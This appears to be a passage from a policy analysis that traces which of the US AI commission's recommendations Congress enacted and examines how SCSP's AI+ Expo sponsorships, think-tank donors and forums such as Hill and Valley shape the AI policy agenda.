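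Congress enacted several of these sections in a narrower form than NSCAI had proposed. NSCAI wanted part-time research posts for professors at four departments, with at least ten posts in each, five of them reserved for AI. The enacted version, in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 249*, covers only the Pentagon but keeps the minimum of five AI posts. NSCAI also suggested rewarding self-directed training with a 24-hour pass for troops and up to eight hours of leave for civilians. ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 248* does have the Pentagon reward people for finishing courses, but only through a pilot program that ended on October 1, 2024.

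NSCAI doesn't deserve sole credit for the workforce measures. ExecutiveGov reports that NSCAI and two other commissions, Solarium and the National Commission on Military, National and Public Service, asked the Armed Services Committees for flexible hiring rules in the same bill. If each commission counted the resulting provisions as its own success, they would be counted three times.

Provisions can also disappear between a House bill and the final act. In mid-October 2026 the fiscal 2027 NDAA was at about the same stage as NSCAI's proposals in the summer of 2020, so the provisions that any group counts as its own in either chamber's text might not become law.

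### What became of eight recommendations

The first four recommendations below come from NSCAI's March 2020 batch and the others from its final report a year later.

| Recommendation | What Congress did | Degree | Money and follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on hiring AI specialists | Section 1751, fiscal 2021 NDAA | Text copied, without the waiver | Needed little money |
| Pentagon AI center reports to the top of the department | Section 232, fiscal 2021 NDAA | Same measure, changed terms | Carried out; undone for the successor office in 2025 |
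| Steering committee on emerging technology | Section 236, fiscal 2021 NDAA, revised a year later | Same measure, changed terms | Optional; authority ended October 1, 2025 |
| National AI research resource | Task force to plan it, fiscal 2021 NDAA | Text partly copied, for the planning half | Pilot opened in 2024, largely on contributed resources |
| 40 percent tax credit for chip factories | 25 percent credit in 2022, raised to 35 percent in 2025 | Same measure, changed terms | In force; needs no yearly appropriation |
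| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | Nothing binding; a 2024 Senate roadmap endorsed the figure | Not enacted | Spending stayed far below it |
| Digital service academy | Scholarship program in the fiscal 2023 NDAA | Same aim only | Pays for study at existing colleges |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Nothing | Not enacted | None |

In 2020 the AI center, then called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was under the Pentagon's chief information officer. NSCAI wanted its director to report to the secretary of defense, or at least to the deputy secretary. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the House subcommittee's draft moved the center under the deputy, a change Langevin credited to NSCAI. Congress enacted the move for two years and let the deputy secretary extend it. In 2022 a larger AI office absorbed the center. That office also reported to the deputy until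 August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The recommendation succeeded by a two-year test, but it's hard to say whether it succeeded by a five-year one.

### The steering committee and its lookalike

NSCAI's proposed steering committee was supposed to get the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to agree on which new technologies to invest in, so two of its three chairs would come from the Pentagon and one from the intelligence director's office. The draft created the committee directly, so the executive branch could not decline to set it up.

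The commission lobbied for the committee during negotiations over the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*. The enacted version was weaker. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, the secretary of defense "may" establish the committee. The text lists seven Pentagon posts and no one from the intelligence agencies, which removes most of the reason for having the committee. But the committee's first duty closely follows NSCAI's wording, including the phrase "organizational change, concept and capability development, and technology investments in emerging technologies".

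A year later Congress moved closer to NSCAI's original recommendation. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* includes all three chairs that NSCAI recommended and postpones the expiry date from October 1, 2024 to October 1, 2025. Someone grading the recommendation in 2022 would therefore have found nearly the committee NSCAI designed, instead of the Pentagon-only version they would have found in early 2021, although the Pentagon and the intelligence director could still choose not to create it.

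Eleven weeks after that authority ran out, the fiscal 2026 NDAA created the AI Futures Steering Committee. The full text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

| Feature | NSCAI draft, March 2020 | Emerging technology committee, as revised in 2021 | AI Futures committee, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it exist? | Yes | No | Yes, by April 1, 2026 |
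| Chairs | Deputy defense secretary, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, principal deputy intelligence director | The same three | Deputy defense secretary and vice chairman only |
| Subject | Emerging technologies, from AI to biotechnology | The same, with a longer list | Advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence |
| Output | Strategy, threat assessments, recommendations | The same, plus advice on budgets | Policy, forecasts, a strategy, and a report by January 31, 2027 |
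| End date | None | October 1, 2025 | December 31, 2027 |

The new committee's similarities to the one NSCAI proposed are weak evidence that it came from NSCAI. The timing fits, two of the chairs are the same, and both committees study what rivals are doing. But the deputy secretary and the vice chairman are the Pentagon's usual pair for matters that cut across the military services, and they also lead its main internal forum on budgets and management, so a drafter who had never heard of NSCAI would probably have picked them. The new section also doesn't reuse the distinctive wording of the 2020 draft, and the committee it creates has no intelligence chair, which NSCAI had to wait a year to get.

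The subject has also changed. NSCAI's 2020 draft listed AI as one technology among several and didn't mention artificial general intelligence. Harper (2025), describing the bill shortly before its passage, notes that the committee must prepare defenses against adversaries' future AI and estimate broadly what resources AI will need. This evidence shows that section 1535 shares an aim with NSCAI's proposal, but it doesn't show a connection between them. A committee aide's email saying "start from section 236" would show one, as would an amendment log like the one from 2020.

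### The research resource, which had two parents

NSCAI proposed the National AI Research Resource because the computing power and data for advanced AI work were mostly held by private companies. It estimated that developing a leading model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is far below today's cost but was already too much for most university researchers. The resource would give them shared access to computing and government data. A task force would write a plan within 180 days, followed by a five-year pilot with $25 million for its first year.

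Congress enacted the task force provision in the fiscal 2021 NDAA but left out the pilot. The provision closely follows NSCAI's draft, which listed seven capabilities that the resource might need. The list started with scalability and secured access control, included "resident data engineering and curation expertise", and ended with a user interface portal. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) gives the law's list, which also has seven items in the same order. Only two differ noticeably from the draft.

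Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) nevertheless claims "a leading role shaping the legislation", and the claim has some support. Its leaders, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, published a call for a national research cloud in March 2020 with the backing of 22 universities, and a footnote in NSCAI's proposal cites it as a similar idea. That June, Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district included Stanford, introduced a separate bill for a task force. The task force may also have entered the law by yet another route. The law puts it inside the National AI Initiative Act, and the House committee's log lists the amendment establishing a national AI initiative under Representative Kendra Horn's name, not Langevin's or Stefanik's.

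So the wording very probably came from NSCAI or from a draft that NSCAI and Stanford shared, though several people had the idea at the same time. NSCAI influenced the law, but the law would probably have existed without the commission.

Funding came slowly after the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years in January 2023. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later that relied heavily on computing time and other help from federal agencies and technology companies. The program was meant to make researchers less dependent on those companies, but the pilot relied partly on their donations.

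### Where the large sums went

The tax credit for chip factories was the most successful of NSCAI's most expensive proposals. NSCAI's final report recommended a refundable credit of 40 percent, which would return $4 billion to a company investing $10 billion in a plant. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set the credit at 25 percent, or $2.5 billion for the same plant, and in July 2025 Congress raised it to 35 percent for factories that come into service from 2026. Companies claim the credit on their tax returns, so it doesn't need yearly approval from appropriations committees, a requirement that kept many of NSCAI's other proposals short of money.

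NSCAI has a weak claim to having originated the credit. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a bill with a 40 percent credit in June 2020, nine months before NSCAI's final report recommended the same rate. The chip industry also wanted the credit, and a global chip shortage in 2021 gave Congress a reason to hurry. The shortage fits Tama's finding that a commission does best when a crisis makes people look for a proposal, but NSCAI was only one of several advocates for the credit.

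NSCAI recommended doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Four senators led by Chuck Schumer adopted the $32 billion target after their closed forums with executives and researchers. Their roadmap, the AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), credits NSCAI and urges Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible.

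The senators' roadmap did not appropriate any money. At the time, agencies were spending roughly a tenth of the recommended amount on non-defense AI research, and in fiscal 2025 they operated under a stopgap that mostly held budgets flat. The roadmap also replaced NSCAI's "research and development" with "innovation", a looser term that could cover spending the commission didn't intend. The recommendation therefore counts as not enacted. Comparing statutes would miss its influence, though, because the senators took their figure from it, and people were still arguing about that figure three years after the commission closed.

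### Two new institutions that Congress didn't build

The final report proposed a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* describes it as modeled on the five military service academies, such as West Point, which implies a campus, a faculty and graduates who owe the government years of work. Congress instead used the fiscal 2023 NDAA to give the name "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" to a Pentagon scholarship program, which pays for students at ordinary colleges who then work for the department. The program kept the service obligation but didn't create an academy, so someone searching the statute for "digital service academy" would wrongly count the recommendation as enacted.

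NSCAI also recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the vice president, to settle technology questions involving security, economic and science policy. Congress never created it. The council would have taken authority from existing White House staff, and a president who wanted one could set it up without Congress, so neither branch had much reason to act.

Smaller requests did much better. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), a defense think tank, found that the fiscal 2022 NDAA adopted many of NSCAI's recommendations on recruiting and managing technical staff. This is roughly what one would expect when a commission works by supplying paragraphs for an annual bill. A paragraph about hiring panels takes little from anyone, while an academy needs decades of funding and would probably set off a fight over which state gets it. A success rate is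 therefore misleading, because the five or ten proposals that mattered most to the commission are a small part of any list of recommendations and fail more often than the rest.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

A recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is harder to classify. Congress created the commission in 2000 as a permanent body that reports every year. In November 2024 it urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence. It also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies.

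On November 24, 2025, a year after a commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, so that researchers can make discoveries faster. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, so the government appeared to have started the project the commission wanted.

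The order matches the commission's recommendation poorly. The recommendation was addressed to Congress, but the order came from the president, who can't appropriate money. The commission wanted to reach general AI before China, while the Genesis Mission applies AI to fields such as energy and materials. The order also lacks the priority rating, the most distinctive item on the commission's list. On the scale used for NSCAI, the order and the recommendation share an aim at most, and only if the aim is defined as broadly as "a big national AI effort."

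The Genesis Mission also had a much closer model than anything the commission proposed. In July 2024, four months before the commission's report, the Energy Department published plans for an initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which would have combined the department's data, supercomputers and AI models for research. The Manhattan Project comparison could also have arisen without the commission. The Energy Department's laboratories grew out of the original project, and by early 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was already calling AI the second Manhattan Project.

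Evidence of the commission's influence could still turn up. An early draft of the order might contain the commission's contracting plan, or an official who worked on the order might say that the report got the president interested. It would also help to know whether the Energy Department's plan had stalled before November 2024 and revived afterward. Without such evidence, the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because people often describe large government technology programs that way.

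In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, joined Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. A standard loose enough to credit the US-China commission with the Genesis Mission would let Schmidt claim some credit too, since the order stops short of the race to general AI that the commission had asked for.

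## Who pays for the expos and think-tank events

Taxpayers paid for NSCAI, but its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is private. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, founded SCSP when the commission closed in October 2021, initially as a project of his family foundation. SCSP runs the AI+ Expo, a free technology fair in Washington where companies buy booths and stage time, and federal officials give speeches. Many think tanks also take money from organizations with a stake in policy, including defense contractors and foreign governments.

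### Sponsorships, donations, contracts and fees

A sponsorship is a payment to an event or its organizer in exchange for agreed benefits, such as a booth, a logo on the wall, reception tickets or a speaking slot. People often use the term for other payments that are made in exchange for different things and fall under different disclosure rules.

| Payment | What the payer gets | What the public can learn |
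|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Benefits from a price list | Usually the sponsor's name, since publicity is part of the purchase; seldom the amount |
| Donation | Support for work the donor likes, with no agreed service in return | Often nothing, because most charities can keep donors' names private |
| Research contract | A report on a subject the payer chooses | Often nothing, unless the report names its funder |
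| Lobbying fee | Contact with officials on the client's behalf | The client, the issues and the money, in quarterly reports |

A research contract can come close to lobbying. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, describes a 2016 case in which another think tank, CNAS, received $250,000 for a private report on an international arrangement that hindered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from importing armed drones. The UAE's ambassador circulated the report among senior Emirati officials and wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". In 2020 the United States announced plans to sell the UAE armed drones, but many other things could have led to that decision in the intervening four years. If the UAE had hired a lobbying firm to make the same case, the firm would have had to register as a foreign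 agent and disclose which offices it contacted.

### How SCSP grew out of the AI commission

Schmidt also chairs SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, became SCSP's president, and Tara Rigler, the former NSCAI spokesperson, became SCSP's senior director of communications. Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who nominated Schmidt to NSCAI, sits on SCSP's board of advisors.

The best public record of SCSP's early funding is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022), a private foundation's tax return for 2021. The foundation had $1.7 billion in assets at the end of that year. The return lists SCSP among the foundation's own charitable activities, separately from its grants to outside groups, such as $25,000 to the Aspen Institute. SCSP's expenses were $2,046,073 for what must have been about three months of work. So the foundation ran SCSP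 directly, and it counted Bajraktari among its own officers.

The return also lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt as major contributors to the foundation. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, which collects the foundation's filings, shows that the foundation paid Bajraktari $579,500 and Rigler $304,750 in 2022, SCSP's first full year. The 2024 filing still lists Bajraktari as SCSP's chief executive, but with no pay, so another organization may have taken over his salary. The foundation paid an SCSP executive vice president $418,971 that year. The foundation, which backs SCSP, received $255 million in contributions in 2024.

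On the 2021 return, the foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. That answer can be consistent with SCSP's stated mission "to make recommendations" for keeping the country competitive in AI and other technologies, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. A private foundation owes a penalty tax on money it spends to support or oppose particular bills, with exceptions for nonpartisan research and for technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. SCSP could therefore publish a report recommending a policy, and advise a committee that asked for it in writing, and the foundation could still answer "No". It would be riskier for SCSP to draft sections of the NDAA and press negotiators to keep them, as NSCAI did.

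SCSP published its first long report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022. Schmidt appeared before a House subcommittee the following March as SCSP's chair, according to his hearing biography, U.S. Congress' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). SCSP also produces a newsletter, a podcast and a weekly show called The President's Tech Brief. In July 2025 it released a statement welcoming White House AI policy, and that October it announced a joint task force with Nvidia on AI and the future of work. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, and would lose sales if such a task force persuaded the government to slow the spread of AI in workplaces.

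Having one very rich backer protects SCSP from pressure by its other funders, since none of them could threaten its payroll by leaving. It also makes SCSP's work depend on the priorities of one family, and Schmidt has his own investments in AI. Unlike NSCAI, SCSP picks its own subjects.

### What a sponsor buys at the AI+ Expo

Entry to the AI+ Expo is free, which draws a crowd. Companies pay for booths to reach that crowd and the officials who attend, and their robots and demonstrations help attract visitors. SCSP promotes access to government to both sponsors and exhibitors. In *Become a Sponsor*, it offers companies a place "in front of the people who fund, govern, and build" American technology, and in *Apply to Exhibit*, it promises them a place before "the agencies and program leaders shaping national tech priorities".

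SCSP's *Sponsorship Levels & Benefits* (2025) gives the prices for the 2026 Expo.

| Level | Price | Booth, with SCSP's valuation | VIP event places | Speaking and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | $25,000 | 100 sq ft ($5,000) | 1 | A 30-minute program in a side room |
| Disruptor | $50,000 | 200 sq ft ($10,000) | 2 | A talk the sponsor develops |
| Innovator | $125,000 | 400 sq ft ($20,000) | 3 | A talk and one 15-minute demonstration |
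| Trailblazer | $300,000 | 600 sq ft ($45,000) | 4 | A talk, two demonstrations, a podcast appearance, a newsletter feature and a named room |

SCSP values the main booth at only 15 to 20 percent of the price at each level. The rest pays for publicity, speaking time and the VIP events, or is support for SCSP. Moving up from Maverick to Disruptor costs $25,000, including $5,000 for extra floor space. For the other $20,000 or so, a company can swap a side room for a proper talk and bring one more person to the VIP events. SCSP doesn't promise in its price list that any official will attend those events.

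If the 36 sponsors of the 2025 Expo had paid these prices, SCSP would have collected between $900,000 and $10.8 million from them. The true figure was probably nearer the bottom, because few companies buy the top package at events like this. Even $10.8 million would be less than 4% of the Schmidt foundation's $313 million in expenses in 2024.

Sponsors' talks must relate to the event's charitable purposes, and sponsors may not plan to use them to advertise products. Tax law may be part of the reason, since a charity generally owes no tax on a sponsorship that buys only an acknowledgment but can owe tax on advertising it sells. The rule keeps sales pitches out of the talks, but it also pushes sponsors toward talking about policy, because they can still describe the national problem their product is meant to solve.

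Exiger, for example, sells AI software for finding weak points in supply chains. SCSP (2026) announced in April that Exiger would return as a sponsor, and the 2026 agenda gave it a session on the central stage called "A New Domain of Warfare: Supply Chains, AI and the Fight for Economic Dominance". An official convinced by that session would want to spend more on supply chain security, and Exiger would be among the companies bidding for the money. The session's argument might still be correct. The announcement doesn't give Exiger's sponsorship level, so it's unclear whether the session was part of its sponsorship package.

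### Officials on the same floor

Federal agencies attend as both exhibitors and guests. George Washington University's invitation to its students for the 2026 Expo listed the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation among the exhibitors, along with Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business. The agencies want recruits and suppliers, and they can look at many products in one afternoon.

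The agenda also included the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, and senior officials from the Commerce, Energy and Labor departments. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, had a session on the Genesis Mission. On the careers stage, Labor's Keith Sonderling was to speak two hours before OpenAI's Felipe Millon, who runs the company's sales to governments. In *The Countdown is On*, Bajraktari (2026) also promised four members of Congress.

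SCSP runs a smaller forum on national security and innovation, The Exchange, alongside the Expo. The forum was named after the late defense secretary Ash Carter in 2025, and its 2026 theme was "America at 300: Force of the Future." SCSP also held a ticketed cocktail reception at the Waldorf Astoria the evening before the 2026 show floor opened. An executive at the 2026 Expo could have heard an official speak, visited the official's agency at its booth and met the official over a drink within a few days, and nobody publishes a record of those conversations.

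Nearly all the figures on the Expo's size come from SCSP, which sells space there. The first Expo was in May 2024. For the second, in June 2025, SCSP reports 36 sponsors, over 500 speakers and more than 15,000 attendees from 84 countries. Its April 2026 announcement about Exiger lists 176 exhibitors for the 2025 Expo, but a week later its announcement about Google listed 156 and repeated the other numbers exactly (SCSP, 2026). One of the two counts is probably a typing error.

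Before the third Expo, in May 2026, SCSP forecast that 20,000 people would attend. SCSP's *AI+ Expo*, written after the event, mentions "hundreds of speakers" but gives no attendance count. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* tells companies to expect more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors at the next Expo. If SCSP based the 18,000 on registrations for 2026, that year's Expo missed its forecast, and attendance was probably lower still, because some people who register for a free event don't turn up. The same page describes the 18,000 as "key decision makers", although its list of attendees includes students.

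### Think tanks and their donors

Think tanks hosted generals and executives long before the Special Competitive Studies Project existed, and several hold events at its Expo. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which took over the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's work, and the Atlantic Council both had sessions there in 2026.

The Quincy Institute's January 2025 brief introduced a public database of funding for 50 think tanks. To choose them, its researchers took a ranking of influential think tanks and replaced the foreign ones with American foreign policy groups. They went through annual reports and donor lists for 2019 to 2023 and recorded money from foreign governments, the US government and about 110 large Pentagon contractors. Many think tanks publish a range for each gift, and for those the researchers counted the lowest figure.

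Foreign governments gave more than $110 million over the five years, and the contractors gave more than $34.7 million. The Atlantic Council received the most contractor money, $10.2 million, followed by CNAS with $6.6 million and the Center for Strategic and International Studies with $4.1 million. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, but about $1.4 billion of that went to the RAND Corporation, which does research for the government under contract.

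These totals are too low, because 18 of the 50 think tanks disclose essentially nothing about their donors. They include FDD and the American Enterprise Institute, although a moderator at one of the institute's events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

The database has a larger gap for AI policy. It includes Palantir and IBM but leaves out foundations, individual donors and most technology companies. A think tank could get most of its budget from AI developers, or from Schmidt's foundation, without any of that money appearing in the database.

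The Quincy Institute's update, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), extends the database to 75 think tanks. It finds more than $7 million from contractors in 2024, about the same as the yearly average for the original 50, and reports that about 40 percent of the think tanks disclose no donors. It also suggests that the money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The data can't support this, because three of the think tanks it criticizes for promoting the war reveal nothing about their donors, so the database has no donations to connect with their views. The original brief warned that none of its data implied causation.

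Many of the think tanks that disclose little told Quincy that their scholars have complete intellectual independence. Some evidence supports this claim. When the Atlantic Council let the UAE's ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran, the author accepted some of his smaller suggestions but kept her main argument. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, and the Heritage Foundation says it has stopped taking money from the defense industry.

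Other evidence suggests that donors can influence research without giving orders. The researchers Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think-tank staff and grant managers who worked on nuclear weapons policy, and found self-censorship and, occasionally, censorship by donors. One grant manager told them that a recipient who was "very disloyal" knew the money might stop. The interviews can't show how common this is, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

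Even if all scholars write what they think, donors still decide which ones can afford to keep writing. Suppose ten analysts work on military AI, and five favor buying more of it. If contractors fund only those five, they can hire assistants, hold conferences and answer calls from congressional aides, while some of the others leave the field. An aide would then hear mostly from supporters, even though nobody had changed anyone's report. In Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, money similarly goes to people who already agree. So the think tanks' reply could be entirely true and still not settle whether the money affects policy.

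Some think tanks also sell access, much as SCSP does. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy, which keeps its donors secret, has advertised private dinners for those who give $25,000 or more. The Wilson Center advertised "intimate and private salon discussions" with its senior program directors for $100,000 a year. The think tanks may record these payments as donations, but the donors get the kind of benefits that sponsors buy.

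Congress learns about some of this funding when think-tank scholars testify. House committees ask for a conflict-of-interest form, though many witnesses ignore it. The Senate has no such form, and officials who hear the same scholars at conferences don't get one either. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified about a Pentagon program to build swarms of drones, he disclosed that Hudson took money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics.

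### The Pentagon's 2025 suspension

In July 2025 the Pentagon stopped sending its people to many of these events, which offers a rough test of how much they matter. It began with the Aspen Security Forum, an annual meeting of officials, executives and experts in Colorado. The day before the forum opened, the department withdrew its speakers. They included the heads of the Space Force, Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon pulls officials from Aspen Security Forum over ‘values’ dispute*. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Breaking Defense that the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD". The Aspen Security Forum (2025) replied that its invitations remained open.

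About a week later the department went further, but officials described the new policy in different ways. SOFX's *Pentagon Suspends Participation in Think Tank and Research Events* (2025) reports that an internal email obtained by Politico suspended participation in all think-tank and research events until further notice. Newsmax's *Pentagon Halts Participation in Think Tank Events* (2025) adds that the suspension covered officers, civil servants and senior enlisted leaders, and that speakers at any approved event would have to submit their remarks in advance. Bertuca (2025), in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, quotes Parnell describing the policy as "a thorough vetting of every event". The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, wrote that officials would avoid "America Last organizations", according to Phillips (2025) in *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks in new move*.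 These descriptions amount to three different policies, a total ban, a screening process and a boycott of disliked groups, and Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) mentions confusion inside the department about what applied to whom.

Contractors and foreign governments often fund think-tank events and use them to pitch products and policies to officials, according to Fox News' *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks in new move*. The Pentagon could have objected to this funding, but in its explanations it objected to the hosts' politics instead. A sponsor could get around that objection by paying for an event with a friendlier host.

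In practice the suspension was selective. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, where contractors, officers and legislators meet every year. The following spring George Washington University was expecting the Defense Department to exhibit at the AI+ Expo, and SCSP was inviting service members to race drones there against AI pilots. SCSP's early list of featured speakers for that Expo includes officials from several other departments but nobody from the Pentagon, which may mean the department was more willing to exhibit than to provide speakers.

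Defense AI policy showed little sign of slowing or changing direction after the suspension, as it might have if conversations at think tanks were a major source of it. Congress still put dozens of AI provisions into that December's NDAA. The Pentagon did demote its AI office in August 2025, but planning for a reorganization like that probably began before the suspension.

This is weak evidence that the events don't matter. The suspension didn't apply to members of Congress, who could still meet executives. Contractors could still meet defense officials privately or during contract negotiations. The administration was also changing defense policy for its own reasons, which would hide any small effect of the missing conversations. The clearest effect may be on the organizers. Those who want defense officials to speak now have a reason to choose panels and topics that the administration will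 approve.

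## Agenda-setting at forums for executives and lawmakers

The Pentagon's withdrawal from think-tank events seems to have changed little in that year's defense bill. But speeches and dinners may matter more earlier, when officials decide which few problems deserve a bill. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and options officials take seriously, not which option they choose. Framing is describing an issue in terms that favor some answers.

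Agenda-setting and framing both differ from persuading someone on a particular vote. Suppose a senator has time for three technology issues this year, and chip exports aren't among them. An executive who gets her to add chip exports has set her agenda, even if she later votes against what he wants. If he gets her to think of chip sales as arming a rival instead of as ordinary trade, he has framed the issue. If he talks her into supporting a bill she meant to oppose, he has persuaded her.

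Framing can have large effects. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safer response when told it would save 200 people for certain, but only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die. Political framing is messier because "a race with China" and "a threat to jobs" describe different things, and a legislator can believe both while spending all her time on one.

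One person can persuade lawmakers, frame an issue, and bring lawmakers together with investors all at once, as Jacob Helberg did with TikTok while advising the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir. WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban* describes him winning over one legislator after another for the 2024 law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a Washington Post story from May 2024, adds that he spent more than a year giving speeches and interviews that described TikTok as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. He also invited lawmakers to dinner with investors who shared his worries about China.

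### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of how subjects reach the agenda is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that an idea that has been around for years suddenly gets attention only when three things coincide.

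Officials have to see a condition as a problem, often because a statistic gets worse or a disaster happens. Specialists need to have a proposal ready that has survived years of discussion because it looks workable and affordable. The politics also have to be favorable, which depends on the public mood, organized interests and who has just won an election. Kingdon calls these the problem, policy and political streams, and he thinks they develop mostly independently. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a short time. People who have been waiting with a favorite proposal then try to present it as a solution to whatever officials are worried about.

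In one of his cases, the outcome depended partly on a meeting. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a way to address rising medical costs, and a doctor, Paul Ellwood, met with its health officials and proposed prepaid group care. The officials took up the plan, and Congress passed a law on health maintenance organizations three years later.

| What has to be in place | What usually changes it | What a forum can supply |
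|---|---|---|
| A recognized problem | Statistics, disasters, complaints about existing programs | Surveys, report cards, a shared description of the danger |
| A ready proposal | Long discussion among specialists | An audience, early objections, allies who will promote it |
| Favorable politics | Elections, public mood, organized interests | A sign that leaders of both parties and wealthy backers are interested |

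A forum can introduce people with proposals to lawmakers before an event it doesn't control, such as an election or a smuggling scandal, opens a policy window. Kingdon also thought that repetition matters, since officials need time to get used to an idea. A forum could therefore have an effect even in a year when it produced no visible result. This makes the theory hard to test, as does people's tendency to recognize a policy window only after a proposal has gone through it.

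### Hill and Valley, from dinner to conference

Helberg founded the Hill and Valley Forum with Christian Garrett, a partner at the investment firm 137 Ventures, and Delian Asparouhov, a co-founder of Varda Space Industries. Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025) reports that they first envisioned 40 people at four tables. About 100 investors and lawmakers came to Helberg's 2022 dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, according to the Daily Herald. He wanted legislators to get to know startups that hoped to sell technology to the Pentagon.

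By March 2023 the group was using the Hill and Valley name. Bloomberg News' *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023) describes a dinner that month where House Speaker Kevin McCarthy joined the cocktail hour. The investor Peter Thiel complained about TikTok, and another investor, Vinod Khosla, warned that whoever dominated AI would have "huge economic power." TikTok's chief executive testified before a House committee the next day, which the organizers called a coincidence. The committee had announced the hearing in January, so the dinner can't have put TikTok on its agenda.

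The Hill and Valley forum held its first public event in May 2024. Senate leader Chuck Schumer was among the speakers, and there was talk of an "AI Pearl Harbor". The forum's growth is hard to measure. TBPN Digest's *Jacob Helberg on Hill and Valley's 10x growth* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that the forum grew tenfold every year. Starting from 40 guests in 2022, that would mean 40,000 by 2025. Tenfold growth in total is much more likely, and it would fit the "hundreds" of participants mentioned in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of Helberg by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

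Much of the money came from firms with a stake in what the guests discussed. Thiel's Founders Fund, Garrett's 137 Ventures and Caffeine Capital backed the March 2023 dinner, and Founders Fund sponsored the dinner again in 2024. Founders Fund and 137 Ventures have invested in the weapons maker Anduril. The Revolving Door Project also lists Palantir as a sponsor of the annual event. By 2026 the funders included OpenAI and Google.

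Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Post that the group wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products and stay out of their way". Helberg called such criticism unhealthy, pointing out that arms makers also profited from the Second World War and that the country benefited even more. His answer is reasonable if the threat is as serious as he thinks. But the sponsors would profit even if the threat were smaller, and legislators who hear about it at the sponsors' dinner get little help in judging how serious it is.

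Besides its public conference, the Hill and Valley Forum runs "Leadership Dialogues", where small groups of policymakers, founders and investors talk candidly. Helberg said in the 2025 interview that legislation comes directly out of forum conversations each year. He may be right, but he has an obvious interest in saying so, and no one can check the claim without a named bill and a named conversation.

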